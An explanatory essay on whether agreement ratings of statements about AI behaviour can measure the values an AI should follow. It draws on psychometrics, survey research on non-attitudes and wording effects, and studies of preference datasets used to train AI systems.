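# Can Agreement Ratings on Behaviour Statements Measure the Values an AI Should Follow?

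## How agreement ratings are turned into value scores

An agreement rating is a person's answer to a statement on an ordered scale, usually from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The American social psychologist Rensis Likert introduced the format in 1932, and psychologists have relied on it ever since. People who study or build AI systems also ask respondents to rate behaviour statements, which describe what an AI system does or should do. They treat the ratings as evidence of how much people care about values such as safety or privacy. A value here is a general priority that holds across situations and competes with other priorities. Some developers also use the results to decide how a system should act.

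Surveys of this broad kind are common. In *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 44 papers based on public surveys about AI, with a median sample of 607 people. They also traced how surveys had influenced US and UK government policy and the plans of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. In alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a study of two "constitutions", written lists of principles for an AI to follow. Fifty people each read six of the principles. For each one, they said whether they agreed with it and whether it would suit an AI for the general US public, then rated on five-point scales how far they agreed that the principle had certain qualities.

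### From statements to a score

A Likert item is one statement together with its response options. *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales* (Sun, Schmidt and Henry, 2025) describes the traditional version, which has five options with a neutral one in the middle and in which the researcher codes the answers as numbers, typically 1 to 5. The answer to a single item may depend on one odd word, so researchers write several items for the same attribute and combine the answers. The set of items is called a scale, and the attribute it is meant to measure is called a construct.

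Stefana, Damiani and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, distinguish a scale from an index. In a scale, the attribute being measured causes the answers, as when anxiety leads a person to agree with many different statements about worry. In an index, the components make up the thing measured, as income and education might make up a person's social position, and they need not be correlated. Anyone who averages ratings into a "safety score" and treats it as a scale is assuming that concern for safety causes the ratings.

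Stefana and colleagues divide scale building into eighteen steps. The main ones are to define the construct, write far more items than needed, have experts and prospective respondents check them, collect ratings from a large sample, keep the items that perform well, and test what remains. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, took nearly all of these main steps to measure how far users feel that a system shares their values. They cut 1,429 items from existing questionnaires to 274, and seven experts then judged the relevance of each. About 600 people watched or read about an AI system at work and rated the remaining 106 items. The final version has thirteen, including "knows why I prefer a certain action" and "led me away from what I wanted".

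Those items describe what a system does. Many surveys instead use items about what a system should do, which are scored the same way. Suppose a company building a home health assistant wants to know how its users weigh safety against privacy. Its researchers write six statements, three for each value, and ask Ruth, who is 74 and lives alone, how much she agrees with each statement.

| Statement | Assigned to | Ruth's rating | Scored as |
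|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant should call an ambulance without asking if I collapse. | Safety | 5 | 5 |
| The assistant should tell my nurse if I miss two doses of my medicine. | Safety | 4 | 4 |
| The assistant should keep its fall sensor on all night. | Safety | 4 | 4 |
| The assistant should ask me before it shows my health records to my family. | Privacy | 4 | 4 |
| The assistant should delete its recordings of my home every evening. | Privacy | 3 | 3 |
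| The assistant may pass my sleep data to my insurer. | Privacy (reverse-worded) | 2 | 4 |

The last item is reverse-worded, so agreeing with it indicates less concern for privacy. The researchers therefore replace its rating x with 6 − x before averaging, as Hegemann and colleagues also do, and Ruth's 2 becomes a 4. Her safety score is (5 + 4 + 4) / 3 = 4.33, and her privacy score is (4 + 3 + 4) / 3 = 3.67.

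With ratings from a few hundred people, the company can compare patients over 70 with their adult children, or one country with another. It can also use the scores to set a target for the assistant. If safety scores higher on average, the developers might write a rule that the assistant should favour safety whenever the two values conflict, and train it to follow that rule. The rule would then apply to situations that none of the six statements mentions, such as whether to ring Ruth's daughter when Ruth is still in bed at noon.

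Hegemann and colleagues suggest a more direct way to use ratings in training, but leave testing it to future work. Users would fill in a six-item version of the scale after an interaction, and a reward model would learn to predict their answers. The reward model is a second AI model whose predicted scores would guide the training of the first.

### The equation behind the average

Averaging looks innocent, but behind it stands a model of where a rating comes from. The usual one, set out for instance in *Practical Person-Fit Assessment with the Linear FA Model*, is a single line:

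rating = intercept + loading × latent variable + error

The latent variable is the unobserved attribute, here Ruth's concern for safety. Because it has to be inferred, statisticians choose a convenient scale for it, on which the average person is at 0 and a person at +1 is one standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance) above average. The intercept is the rating an item is expected to get from an average person, whose latent variable is 0. The loading is how many points the expected rating rises for each unit of the latent variable. Error is everything else that affected this answer, such as a misread word or a memory that only this statement brings up.

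Invented numbers make this easier to see. Let Ruth be at +1. Almost everyone wants the ambulance, so that item has a high intercept, 4.2, and a low loading, 0.3. The model expects a rating of 4.5 from her. She ticked 5, which leaves an error of 0.5. The fall sensor divides people more: intercept 3.2, loading 0.7, expected rating 3.9, error 0.1. For the missed doses take 3.7 and 0.5, which gives an expected 4.2 and an error of −0.2. Average the three lines and Ruth's score comes apart like this:

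4.33 = 3.70 (intercepts) + 0.50 (loadings × Ruth's concern) + 0.13 (errors)

Most of the score, then, reflects how readily an average person agrees with the three statements. Only the half point in the middle reflects Ruth's concern for safety. The errors partly cancel, and would cancel further with more items, as long as they are unrelated to one another after accounting for the latent variable. The intercepts, however, never cancel in a single person's score. If the privacy statements had an average intercept of 3.2, an average respondent would score half a point higher on safety than on privacy without caring more than other people about either. In that case, three quarters of the gap between Ruth's two scores would come from the wording.

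This is one reason to compare only scores from the same items. The intercepts then drop out of the comparison, as long as they are the same for all respondents, which is part of measurement invariance. Hegemann and colleagues have no norms for their scale, so they advise using its scores only to compare systems, conditions or points in time.

Ratings come in whole numbers, but the equation yields decimals. *Does strict invariance matter?* sets out a more careful version, in which the equation generates an unseen continuous response and cut-points called thresholds turn that response into one of the available ratings. Researchers also don't know the intercepts, the loadings or Ruth's position in advance. They estimate the intercepts and loadings from the way many people's answers rise and fall together, using a family of methods called factor analysis.

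### Repeatable scores and meaningful scores

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses two terms from the social sciences, reliability and construct validity, to distinguish two ways a score can go wrong. A score is reliable if similar inputs give similar outputs. The paper describes a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience whom a statistical model rated at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching could hardly have changed that much, so the score was unreliable. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of what it is named after. Jacobs and Wallach stress that this is a matter of degree, so no single test can settle whether a questionnaire is valid, and the case for it can become stronger or weaker.

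Questionnaire studies often report a second form of reliability, consistency between items. The standard statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people who rate one item high also rate the others high. Researchers commonly treat an alpha of 0.70 as acceptable.

Ratings can be highly consistent even when the statements mean nothing. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* (Arias et al., 2020) describes experiments in which a researcher named Maul asked people to rate their agreement with lorem ipsum, the scrambled Latin used as filler text. Alpha was 0.96, and a single factor accounted for 92% of the variance that the items shared, which would normally count as a good result. Maul then removed the sentences and left only item numbers to respond to, and alpha was again 0.96.

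To find out where the consistency came from, Arias et al. gave 548 people a set of made-up adjectives. The standard one-factor model fitted almost perfectly, but the sample was better described as a mixture of people who kept to the midpoint, people who kept disagreeing, and people who answered more or less at random. Each person in the first two groups answered steadily from item to item, which is enough to raise alpha. So a high alpha for the company's three safety statements would show that something steady lies behind the answers, but not whether it is concern for safety.

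The distinction matters more when a score is used to make decisions. Jacobs and Wallach discuss software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest needs, and it ranked them by predicted cost. Costs are on record, so adding them up twice gives the same sum. But Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different costs because their access to care differed, and only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black.

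### The inference in seven premises

The company wants to get from Ruth's six ticks to a rule for its assistant. Written out, the inference needs these premises:

1. **The statement bears on the value.** Agreement that the assistant should call an ambulance unasked has to do with safety, rather than mainly with, say, how much Ruth minds being a burden.
2. **The respondent has a view.** Ruth holds some opinion about deleting recordings every evening, and her 3 expresses it.
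3. **The rating reflects content.** Ruth ticked 5 because of what the sentence says. A general habit of agreeing with statements did not produce it.
4. **The items share the intended cause.** Concern for safety lies behind all three safety ratings and explains why they go together.
5. **Scores compare across groups.** A safety score of 4.33 indicates the same level of concern in Ruth as in a 25-year-old who answered in another language.
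6. **Scores predict choices between values.** When the assistant can protect someone only by exposing something private, people with scores like Ruth's will tend to choose protection.
7. **What people endorse bears on what an AI should do.** That patients favour safety is a reason, of some weight, for the assistant to favour it.

Researchers can test the third to sixth premises statistically. They can check whether people agree with both a statement and its reverse, whether the ratings cluster as the assignment to values implies, whether intercepts and loadings match between groups, and whether scores are consistent with what the same people choose when they must give something up. They can partly test the second premise by asking Ruth again in a month and seeing whether she still answers 3, but they can't determine from the data how stable an answer must be to count as a view.

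The first premise needs argument, even when numbers are used to support it. Hegemann and colleagues kept a candidate item if the seven experts' average relevance rating for it was above 2.5 on a four-point scale. That average summarises the experts' judgements, and each judgement is only as good as the expert's reasons for thinking that the statement belongs to the construct. Those reasons depend on what the construct is. Jacobs and Wallach make this point about fairness, which people understand in conflicting ways. They argue that a dispute over which understanding to measure is a dispute about values, and they want people to debate it openly as one instead of hiding it in the mathematics.

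The seventh premise is a moral and political claim. Survey data can show that people endorse a rule, but concluding that the assistant should follow it also requires an argument about whose endorsement counts, and for what.

Some uses of ratings don't need all seven. A company that adjusts Ruth's assistant to her own answers doesn't need the fifth, and a researcher who only wants to describe opinion doesn't need the seventh.

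## What a behaviour statement can say about a value

Ruth's company filed the ambulance statement under safety. The first premise is that it belongs there, so that her rating reflects how much she cares about safety. To check this premise, we need to know what a value is and what else a person might express by ticking a box.

### Values, goals, preferences and attitudes

Most alignment researchers who define values borrow their definition from the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) lists six features of values that theorists broadly agree on. Values are beliefs tied to emotion. They refer to desirable goals, they hold across situations, and people use them as standards for judging actions, policies and other people. Each person ranks their values by importance, and the relative importance of the relevant values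 guides their actions. Schwartz's theory treats safety as part of a broader value, security, which also includes the stability of society and of relationships.

An attitude is narrower than a value. It is a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular action, object or situation, such as the fall sensor in Ruth's hallway. One night of false alarms could turn her against the sensor without making her care less about safety.

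McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that researchers used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably for what an AI should align with. They suggest a hierarchy instead, with values as the most general level. In a given context, people form goals from their values, and their preferences are how they rank the available options in light of both. Ruth might value safety, have the goal of getting help quickly after a fall, and prefer a call to her daughter over an ambulance. McKinlay and colleagues note that someone who inspects a goal will not necessarily see which values led to it, so working back up the hierarchy is harder than working down it.

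An agreement rating doesn't give a full preference, because Ruth rates the ambulance statement without seeing the alternative. She reports an attitude to one described behaviour, and the researcher has to infer a value from it.

Many alignment papers don't define values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) started from four much-cited papers on training AI systems, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and reviewed the 94 for which value alignment was a central concern. Two of the researchers coded each paper against a list of questions. Of the 94 papers, 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, although 90% treated values as measurable. Most (82%) used preferences in place of values. Typically, people or other AI models picked the better of two responses, and their choices served as the data.

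The 82% partly reflects where the researchers started their search, since all four starting papers deal with training on human preferences. The 79% is uncertain because pairs of coders agreed only 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value. Their kappa was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Still, papers with a definition would be the majority only if the coders had misread more than a quarter of the sample.

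### Prescriptions, judgements and reports of trust

The statements in AI questionnaires also differ in subject. Some are about how an AI should behave, some are judgements of an output the respondent has just seen, and others are about trust in a system. Researchers who pool them under one heading, such as "safety", are combining measures of different things.

| Statement | Kind | What agreement most directly expresses |
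|---|---|---|
| The assistant should call an ambulance without asking if I collapse. | Prescription | Approval of a way of behaving |
| This answer about my medicine was safe. | Judgement of an output | A belief about one answer, measured against some standard |
| I can trust this assistant with my medicine. | Report of trust | An attitude to one system |

Ruth may rate the answer about medicine 5 because she doesn't know that the dose is dangerous, while a pharmacist who cares just as much about safety rates it 1. They differ only in what they know, but if the word were "fair" instead of "safe", they might also be applying different standards.

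Trust is harder to classify because policymakers often cite it as a value alongside safety and fairness, as McKinlay and colleagues found. Yet "I can trust this assistant" expresses a view of a particular object, which makes it an attitude in Schwartz's sense. That attitude can even conflict with the value researchers group it with. Someone who cares a great deal about safety has good reason to distrust an untested assistant. If the company averaged the trust item into its measure of concern for safety, its most careful patients would get lower scores.

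People can think it important that AI systems deserve trust, which is a related value. A statement of this value would have to mention that importance, and someone who trusts no existing system could still agree with it. The perceived-alignment scale of Hegemann and colleagues likewise consists of reports about a system, so a high score doesn't show which values the system's users hold.

"Safety" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean a property of the assistant, such as missing one fall in fifty; a perception, such as Ruth's belief that the assistant never misses a fall; or a value, which shows in how much privacy she would give up to have fewer falls missed. A survey in which nine in ten patients agree that the assistant is safe is good evidence about the perception, but it is little evidence about the property and doesn't show how any of the patients rank safety.

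### One answer from several values, several answers from one

Prescriptions seem to be the best candidates because they at least concern what people want an AI to do, but people can want the same thing for different reasons. Ruth may tick 5 for the ambulance statement because she cares about her safety. Her neighbour may tick 5 because he thinks doctors should make such decisions. A care home manager may tick 5 because someone could sue if no ambulance comes.

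In political surveys, the same choice can be associated with different values in different samples. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart devised a short index in which people choose among goals for their country. Researchers use the choices to classify people as "materialist", putting economic and physical security first, or "postmaterialist". Schwartz compared the choices with fuller measures of personal values in eleven samples from seven countries. Choosing "fighting rising prices" was associated with security, conformity and tradition in about a third of the samples, and with power and achievement in another third. In the rest, the pattern varied. Wanting "more say in important government decisions" was usually associated with independence and concern for others. In Israel, however, people who emphasised security, conformity and tradition favoured it most. Schwartz attributes this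 to the government of the day pursuing policies that conservative groups hated, and to these groups feeling ignored.

For this reason he calls it "hazardous" to infer value priorities from agreement with specific opinions. He suggests asking instead about many opinions in many areas of life and looking for consistencies, which may not exist. Asking people for their reasons is of limited help because, according to Schwartz (2022), values rarely enter awareness in everyday decisions until an action has conflicting implications for things the person cherishes. The ambulance statement mentions no such conflict.

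The inference can also fail in the other direction, when people with the same values give different answers because they believe different things. Suppose Ruth and her neighbour Tom weigh the outcomes identically. Each counts an ambulance after a real collapse as a gain of 100 points, and a needless one, with its broken door and its embarrassment, as a loss of 10. If p is the share of the assistant's calls that would follow a real collapse, the expected value of a call is:

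100p − 10(1 − p)

This is positive whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. Ruth thinks half the calls would be real, so she expects a gain of 45 points and agrees. Tom has the same values as Ruth, but his smoke alarm often goes off when he makes toast, and he thinks only one call in twenty would be real. He expects a loss of 4.5 points and disagrees. Ines shares Ruth's belief but minds a needless ambulance five times as much, counting it as a loss of 50 points. She still expects a gain of 25 points, so she gives the same answer as Ruth even though their values differ.

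The statement literally covers only real collapses, but people who have lived with alarms may well think of false alarms too. The company could include the error rate in the statement, or ask people separately how reliable they think the sensors are. Adding more statements about the same assistant would help less, because all three safety statements describe it acting on what its sensors detect. Distrust of the sensors could therefore lower all three ratings, just as low concern for safety would. Statements about cars, medicines and banks would not all depend on people's trust in these sensors.

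The European Social Survey team raised a version of this objection to the questionnaire Schwartz proposed for the survey. One item describes a person who "looks for adventures and likes to take risks", and agreement counts towards valuing excitement. The team pointed out that two people could find an exciting life equally important but differ in their liking for risk. Schwartz answered that each item needed two sentences to sound like a real person, and that his group had reworded the items until respondents rarely found the sentences inconsistent. The team was not convinced and planned an experiment to test whether the two sentences in each item measured the same thing.

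### When the answers make up the construct

So far the discussion has treated the company's questionnaire as a scale and not as an index. Psychologists call the items of a scale reflective indicators and the components of an index formative ones. An index has an equation of its own, with the construct on the left-hand side:

construct = w₁ × component 1 + w₂ × component 2 + w₃ × component 3

The weights w set how much each component counts. Jacobs and Wallach use social position to show why the choice of components matters. An artist with a large fortune and a small income has a higher position than the income alone would suggest. Leaving out wealth would therefore change what the score measures, even if income and wealth were only loosely related.

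Factor analysis assumes the reflective arrangement. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) states the underlying principle of local independence, which is that answers to different items are statistically unrelated among people with the same position on the latent variable. If concern for safety is all that connects answers about the fall sensor with answers about the missed doses, then among patients with equal concern, those who favour the sensor should be no more likely than the others to want the nurse told about missed doses. The analysis looks for latent variables that make this true. Components of a formative construct need no common cause, so they may fail this test without being faulty.

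Suppose the company wants to know how safe its assistant seems to patients. It asks them whether the assistant notices falls, gives correct doses and keeps strangers from unlocking the front door. Answers about the door may correlate only weakly with answers to the other two questions, and a routine factor analysis would then flag the door question for removal. The shortened questionnaire would be more consistent, but it would no longer measure whether patients think the assistant protects them from intruders.

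On Schwartz's account, concern for safety should be reflective, because he treats values as motivations that underlie opinions and actions. His choice of items fits this account less clearly, because he chose them to cover the different parts of each value. Tradition, for example, combines religious observance with being content with what one has. Among Israeli students, Cronbach's alpha for tradition was only 0.37, far below the usual standard of 0.70. Yet when Israeli students answered the questionnaire twice, two weeks apart, their tradition scores correlated at 0.81. Schwartz argues that choosing items to raise alpha would make them more alike and lose the breadth of the value. That defence is reasonable, but we cannot tell from alpha whether tradition is one broad motive that shows up weakly in each item or a sum of piety and modesty.

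Good statistical fit would not settle the matter either, as Arias et al. showed with their made-up adjectives. Borsboom and colleagues point out that if people at a certain level of intelligence have a 70% chance of solving a problem, this could mean that each of them would solve it seven times in ten, or that 70% of them would always solve it and the rest never would. Testing many people once cannot distinguish these possibilities. Similarly, a model that fits data from 300 patients supports at most the claim that differences in concern for safety explain differences between patients. It doesn't show that Ruth ticked 5 because of her own concern.

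### Two ideas of validity

How much this matters depends on what one means by a valid measure. *The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. By this definition, the company would need to show that patients have something that deserves the name "concern for safety", and that having more of it makes them tick higher numbers. If the ratings vary mostly because patients have different opinions about sensors, the questionnaire measures something else.

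An older tradition holds that researchers validate the inferences they draw from a test rather than the test itself. The American psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that they do this by checking whether scores relate to other variables as the theory of the construct predicts. Samuel Messick later extended the idea to the uses of scores and their consequences. On this view, the same ratings could support a report on what patients think of the assistant but not justify a rule for training it.

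The two views lead to different conclusions when scores show the expected correlations for the wrong reason. If the ambulance ratings depend on deference to doctors, and deferential patients also happen to worry more about safety, the ratings will correlate with other signs of concern for safety. That correlation supports the ratings as a measure of this concern if validity rests on relations between scores, but under the causal definition they do not measure it. The causal definition is harder to satisfy, though, because nobody can observe the attribute apart from its effects. It also helps little when people disagree about what the attribute is, as they do about fairness.

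Jacobs and Wallach mostly follow Messick's tradition. They want researchers to look at several kinds of evidence, including whether a score covers the whole construct, whether it unintentionally measures other constructs, and how its use affects people. They also warn that measures can agree because they share a flaw. COMPAS, a program that rates how likely US defendants are to reoffend, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Its scores would probably correlate with those of other programs that rely on arrests, but the correlation would not reveal that police arrest some innocent people and miss some crimes. Similarly, two safety questionnaires built from statements about home assistants could agree because opinions about sensors influenced the answers to both.

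On either view, the company would be better off making a narrower claim. Its three statements are much better evidence of how far patients want this assistant to act on its own in an emergency than of how they rank safety among their values. A score named for that narrower preference would need less support, but it would also give less guidance about situations the statements don't cover.

### Why not ask about values directly?

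Behaviour statements are indirect evidence of a value, but asking people directly how important safety is to them also has problems. Schwartz tried the direct approach for years with an earlier questionnaire, the Schwartz Value Survey, which presents abstract values with a short explanation and asks how important each is as a guiding principle in the respondent's life. People rated most of them important, so to get any spread in the answers he had to use a nine-point scale, from −1 to 7, with most of its points at the important end. Older people and those with little schooling found the task hard, and different people understood the same phrase differently. He also notes that few people spend time thinking about what is important to them. McKinlay and colleagues similarly report from the alignment literature that people struggle to express their values outside concrete examples.

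There is a good case for concrete statements, and Schwartz acted on it in his newer questionnaire, which describes people and has respondents answer "How much like you is this person?" One portrait describes someone who finds it important to live in secure surroundings and avoids danger. Even here, some goals were so popular that almost everyone claimed to resemble the person described, so Schwartz's group added the word "very" to four of the 21 portraits so that answers would vary more.

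Schwartz then checked the portraits against the abstract survey in a sample of Israeli students. Security scores from the two questionnaires correlated at 0.67, and each correlated less strongly with every other value on the other questionnaire. This is decent evidence that people's reactions to concrete descriptions can reveal a general priority. But the portraits describe concretely what a person wants and include little about the situation. "He avoids anything that might endanger his safety" applies at home, at work and on the road. Ruth's ambulance statement specifies the place, the device and the event, so agreement with it also depends on beliefs about sensors and doctors. Schwartz's defence of concrete wording therefore covers only part of what the company did.

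*ValueCompass* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 of Schwartz's named values with four concrete scenarios in which an AI assists with healthcare, education, writing or public-sector decisions. For each value, respondents rated from −2 to 2 how far they agreed that AI assistants "should align with" it, or marked it as irrelevant. The researchers surveyed 112 people in seven countries and compared their answers with those of five language models. The closest model averaged 0.529 on a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1.

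When a statement names the value, respondents don't have to guess which value the behaviour stands for, but it is unclear what it means for an AI to "align with" wealth. It could mean that the assistant helps its user become rich, or that it wants money itself. Many respondents marked wealth, health and enjoying life as irrelevant, with explanations such as "AI is robots", which suggests that they took the second reading. Each combination of country and scenario also had only four respondents, so one person who switched from 2 to −2 after reading the phrase differently would move the average by a full point.

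The list of values also mattered. When Shen and colleagues let respondents say in their own words which values AI should uphold, some named privacy and some named transparency, neither of which is among Schwartz's 56 values. Schwartz compiled his list to describe what people want from their own lives, so it omits some of what they want from AI.

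## Whether respondents hold a view before they are asked

Ruth gave a 3, the middle rating, to the statement that the assistant should delete its recordings of her home every evening. She may have weighed the matter and found the reasons for and against about equal, or she may never have thought about recordings before the questionnaire and ticked the middle box to move on. The form has no "no opinion" box, so the researchers enter a 3 in either case and count it as moderate concern for privacy.

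### Four accounts of unstable answers

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the American political scientist Philip Converse examined surveys in which the same people answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people switched sides between interviews, but nearly as many switched one way as the other, so overall opinion barely changed. Answers four years apart also matched about as well as answers two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the match would have been weaker over the longer gap.

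Converse's explanation was that many respondents had no view and were guessing. Researchers now call such answers non-attitudes. He showed that the data could fit a deliberately extreme model in which some people hold a fixed view and the rest in effect flip a coin each time. Suppose 30% of respondents change their answer to a yes-or-no question between two interviews. Coin-flippers change half the time, so under this model 60% of respondents must be flipping coins. The 70% who repeated their answer are the 40% of all respondents who have a view and the 30% whose coin landed the same way twice. That means only four in seven of those who gave the same answer twice have a view.

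Another political scientist, Christopher Achen, argued in 1975 that inconsistent answers were due more to vague questions than to respondents having no view. A person with a firm view can give two different answers if the question is unclear enough, and researchers can't tell from two interviews alone whether someone has a firm view or is guessing.

John Zaller's 1992 account falls between these two. He proposed that most people hold considerations on both sides of an issue and answer from whichever come to mind. Ruth may dislike the thought of strangers listening to her, but remember that a recording once helped her doctor. Suppose 70% of her considerations favour deletion and she answers from the first one that occurs to her. She will agree seven times in ten, and two of her answers will match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A coin-flipper's answers match 50% of the time, so asking twice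 does little to distinguish them. Over many occasions, though, Ruth's answers will favour deletion, while the coin-flipper's will split about evenly. Zaller later acknowledged that his model overlooks some attitudes that are harder to shape, including those of people who follow one issue closely.

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference while they are answering, and that the way they are asked affects which preference they construct. In his best-known evidence, many people choose the gamble with the better chance of winning, yet put a higher price on the one with the bigger prize. On this account, giving the same answer twice doesn't prove that a person already held the view, because the same question can lead them to construct the same preference each time.

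| What lies behind Ruth's 3 | Same question a month later | Same question in other words |
|---|---|---|
| A settled view | About 3 again | About 3, if she reads it the same way |
| Mixed considerations (Zaller) | Varies around a steady average | Shifts towards the considerations that the new words bring to mind |
| A preference built from the question (Slovic) | Much the same | Shifts, often in the same direction as other people's answers |
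| No view (Converse) | Unrelated to the first answer | No predictable shift |

### When a rewording changes the question

Wording effects are among the oldest findings in survey research. In an experiment that Donald Rugg reported in 1941, some respondents were asked whether the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should allow them. Among those with an opinion, 54% said it should forbid the speeches, but 75% said it should not allow them. The two answers amount to the same policy, but a person who dislikes both such speeches and censorship can say no to both questions, because neither offers an answer that fits the view they hold.

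Wording can also present the same outcome as a gain or a loss. In a classic 1981 study, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they said the first programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they said instead that 400 people would die under it, only 22% preferred it.

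The company could easily produce such an effect by accident. Ruth gave a 4 to "The assistant should tell my nurse if I miss two doses of my medicine." Here are two other ways to put it:

- If I miss two doses of my medicine, the assistant should let my nurse know.
- The assistant should report me to my nurse if I miss two doses of my medicine.

All three sentences call for the same message on the same occasions, so they are equivalent as instructions to the assistant. The first rewording probably makes Ruth think of the same things as the original does. But "report me" suggests that she has done something wrong, and she might give that version a 2.

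Whether that 2 is a mistake depends on what she was picturing. If she took "report" to mean a formal complaint and a scolding, she was rating a different behaviour, and both her answers can be right. The company could find out by showing her the two sentences together and asking what the assistant would do differently under each. If she says "nothing" and makes her ratings match, she considers the gap a mistake. If she says "nothing" but keeps the ratings different, the harsher word may have made her think of something she cares about, such as her dignity, that she overlooked when she read the gentler one. Neither rating is then obviously the true one, and averaging them would hide the problem.

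Researchers can misjudge equivalence too. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" as an example of logically equivalent principles that might get different levels of agreement. But many people would hesitate to call an assistant honest if it kept quiet about Ruth's worrying blood test, even though it had not necessarily deceived her.

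People who write behaviour statements also have to decide what to call the system. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues gave each of 397 people one of ten terms for a system and had them rate, from 1 to 5, their agreement with statements about it, such as that it "is complex". The choice of term explained 44% of the variation in how familiar the system seemed, 18% in how competent and 11% in how complex. People rated "artificial intelligence" as more competent than "algorithm". Some of these differences are to be expected from people who understand the terms, since most have used a computer program and few have knowingly used a "sophisticated statistical model".

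Their second experiment is a better test, because only the noun in the story changed. In total, 622 people read about a system or a human manager that either assigned a task to a factory worker or evaluated a call-centre worker. Overall, people rated the decision as fairer and trusted it more when it came from an "algorithm" than from "artificial intelligence". When the decision was about assigning a task, they trusted an "algorithm" or "artificial intelligence" less than the manager, but their trust in a "computer program" or "robot" did not differ significantly from their trust in the manager. A researcher studying task assignment could therefore have found either that people trust automated systems less than managers or that there is no significant difference, depending on the noun used.

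The label had no effect on a seven-item measure of procedural justice, or on whether people thought the system would do better than a human at thirteen tasks. Langer and colleagues suggest that label effects may average out over several items, and that comparing a system with a human may lead people to treat all the labels as "not a human", but they did not test either idea.

There is also no simple rule for predicting the effect of a label. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) asked 954 people which of two invented products they would trust more, one described in human-like language and the other without it. The human-like language made no difference overall, though it seemed to matter for some products. So the company would have to test "assistant", "AI" and "program" on its own patients.

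### Ratings that change when the content does not

Developers often train AI systems with a reward model that has learned from people's judgements of responses, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ghafouri and colleagues used two existing datasets to examine whether such judgements reflect preferences at all.

The first study, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), had 1,500 people from 75 countries hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rate the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which participants couldn't see. Before the conversations, participants also used sliders to say how far they agreed with statements about how an AI should behave. Average agreement that it was important for an AI to be factual, fluent and helpful ranged from 86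 to 89 out of 100. Average agreement that it was important for an AI to reflect their own values was 54, and the answers formed almost a bell curve. That shape could mean that many people held moderate views or that many had never considered the question.

In the second dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), annotators in the United States rated how harmful various requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues used software that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of near-identical items rated by the same person. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart, roughly one standard deviation of the differences between a person's scores. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

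The PRISM figure is less reliable than it looks. In 70 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, the prompts were identical but the responses differed, so the person may have been reacting to a real difference. At the same similarity threshold, an appendix gives a much higher rate of 55% (24,138 of 43,933 pairs). That larger pool probably includes different models' responses to the same prompt, which people have good reason to score differently.

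For a stricter test, the researchers kept only the inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, the response and the model were all the same. That left 44 cases, with an average gap of 35 points, which they sorted by hand:

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
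| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

The scores show that something went wrong, but the labels are the researchers' interpretations. They called a case a non-attitude largely because they couldn't think of a stable preference that anyone might have about, say, a greeting, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases with generic content ended up in that category. They also selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the 57% they classed as non-attitudes can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole.

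Some of the repeats may not have been rated on separate occasions. After the first turn of a conversation, PRISM showed two responses from the same model together, and these could be identical. Someone who sees the same reply twice on one screen may score one copy lower just to pick a winner. Four of the nine published examples also include a score of exactly 50, which an untouched slider would record if it started in the middle.

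The PluriHarms data can be used to test whether people's ratings change when a prompt is reworded. The 673 pairs of ratings come from 100 people and only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of those prompt pairs equivalent in meaning. On those three, 70.8% of the paired ratings differed by 15 points or less, 12.5% by 16 to 30, and 16.7% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

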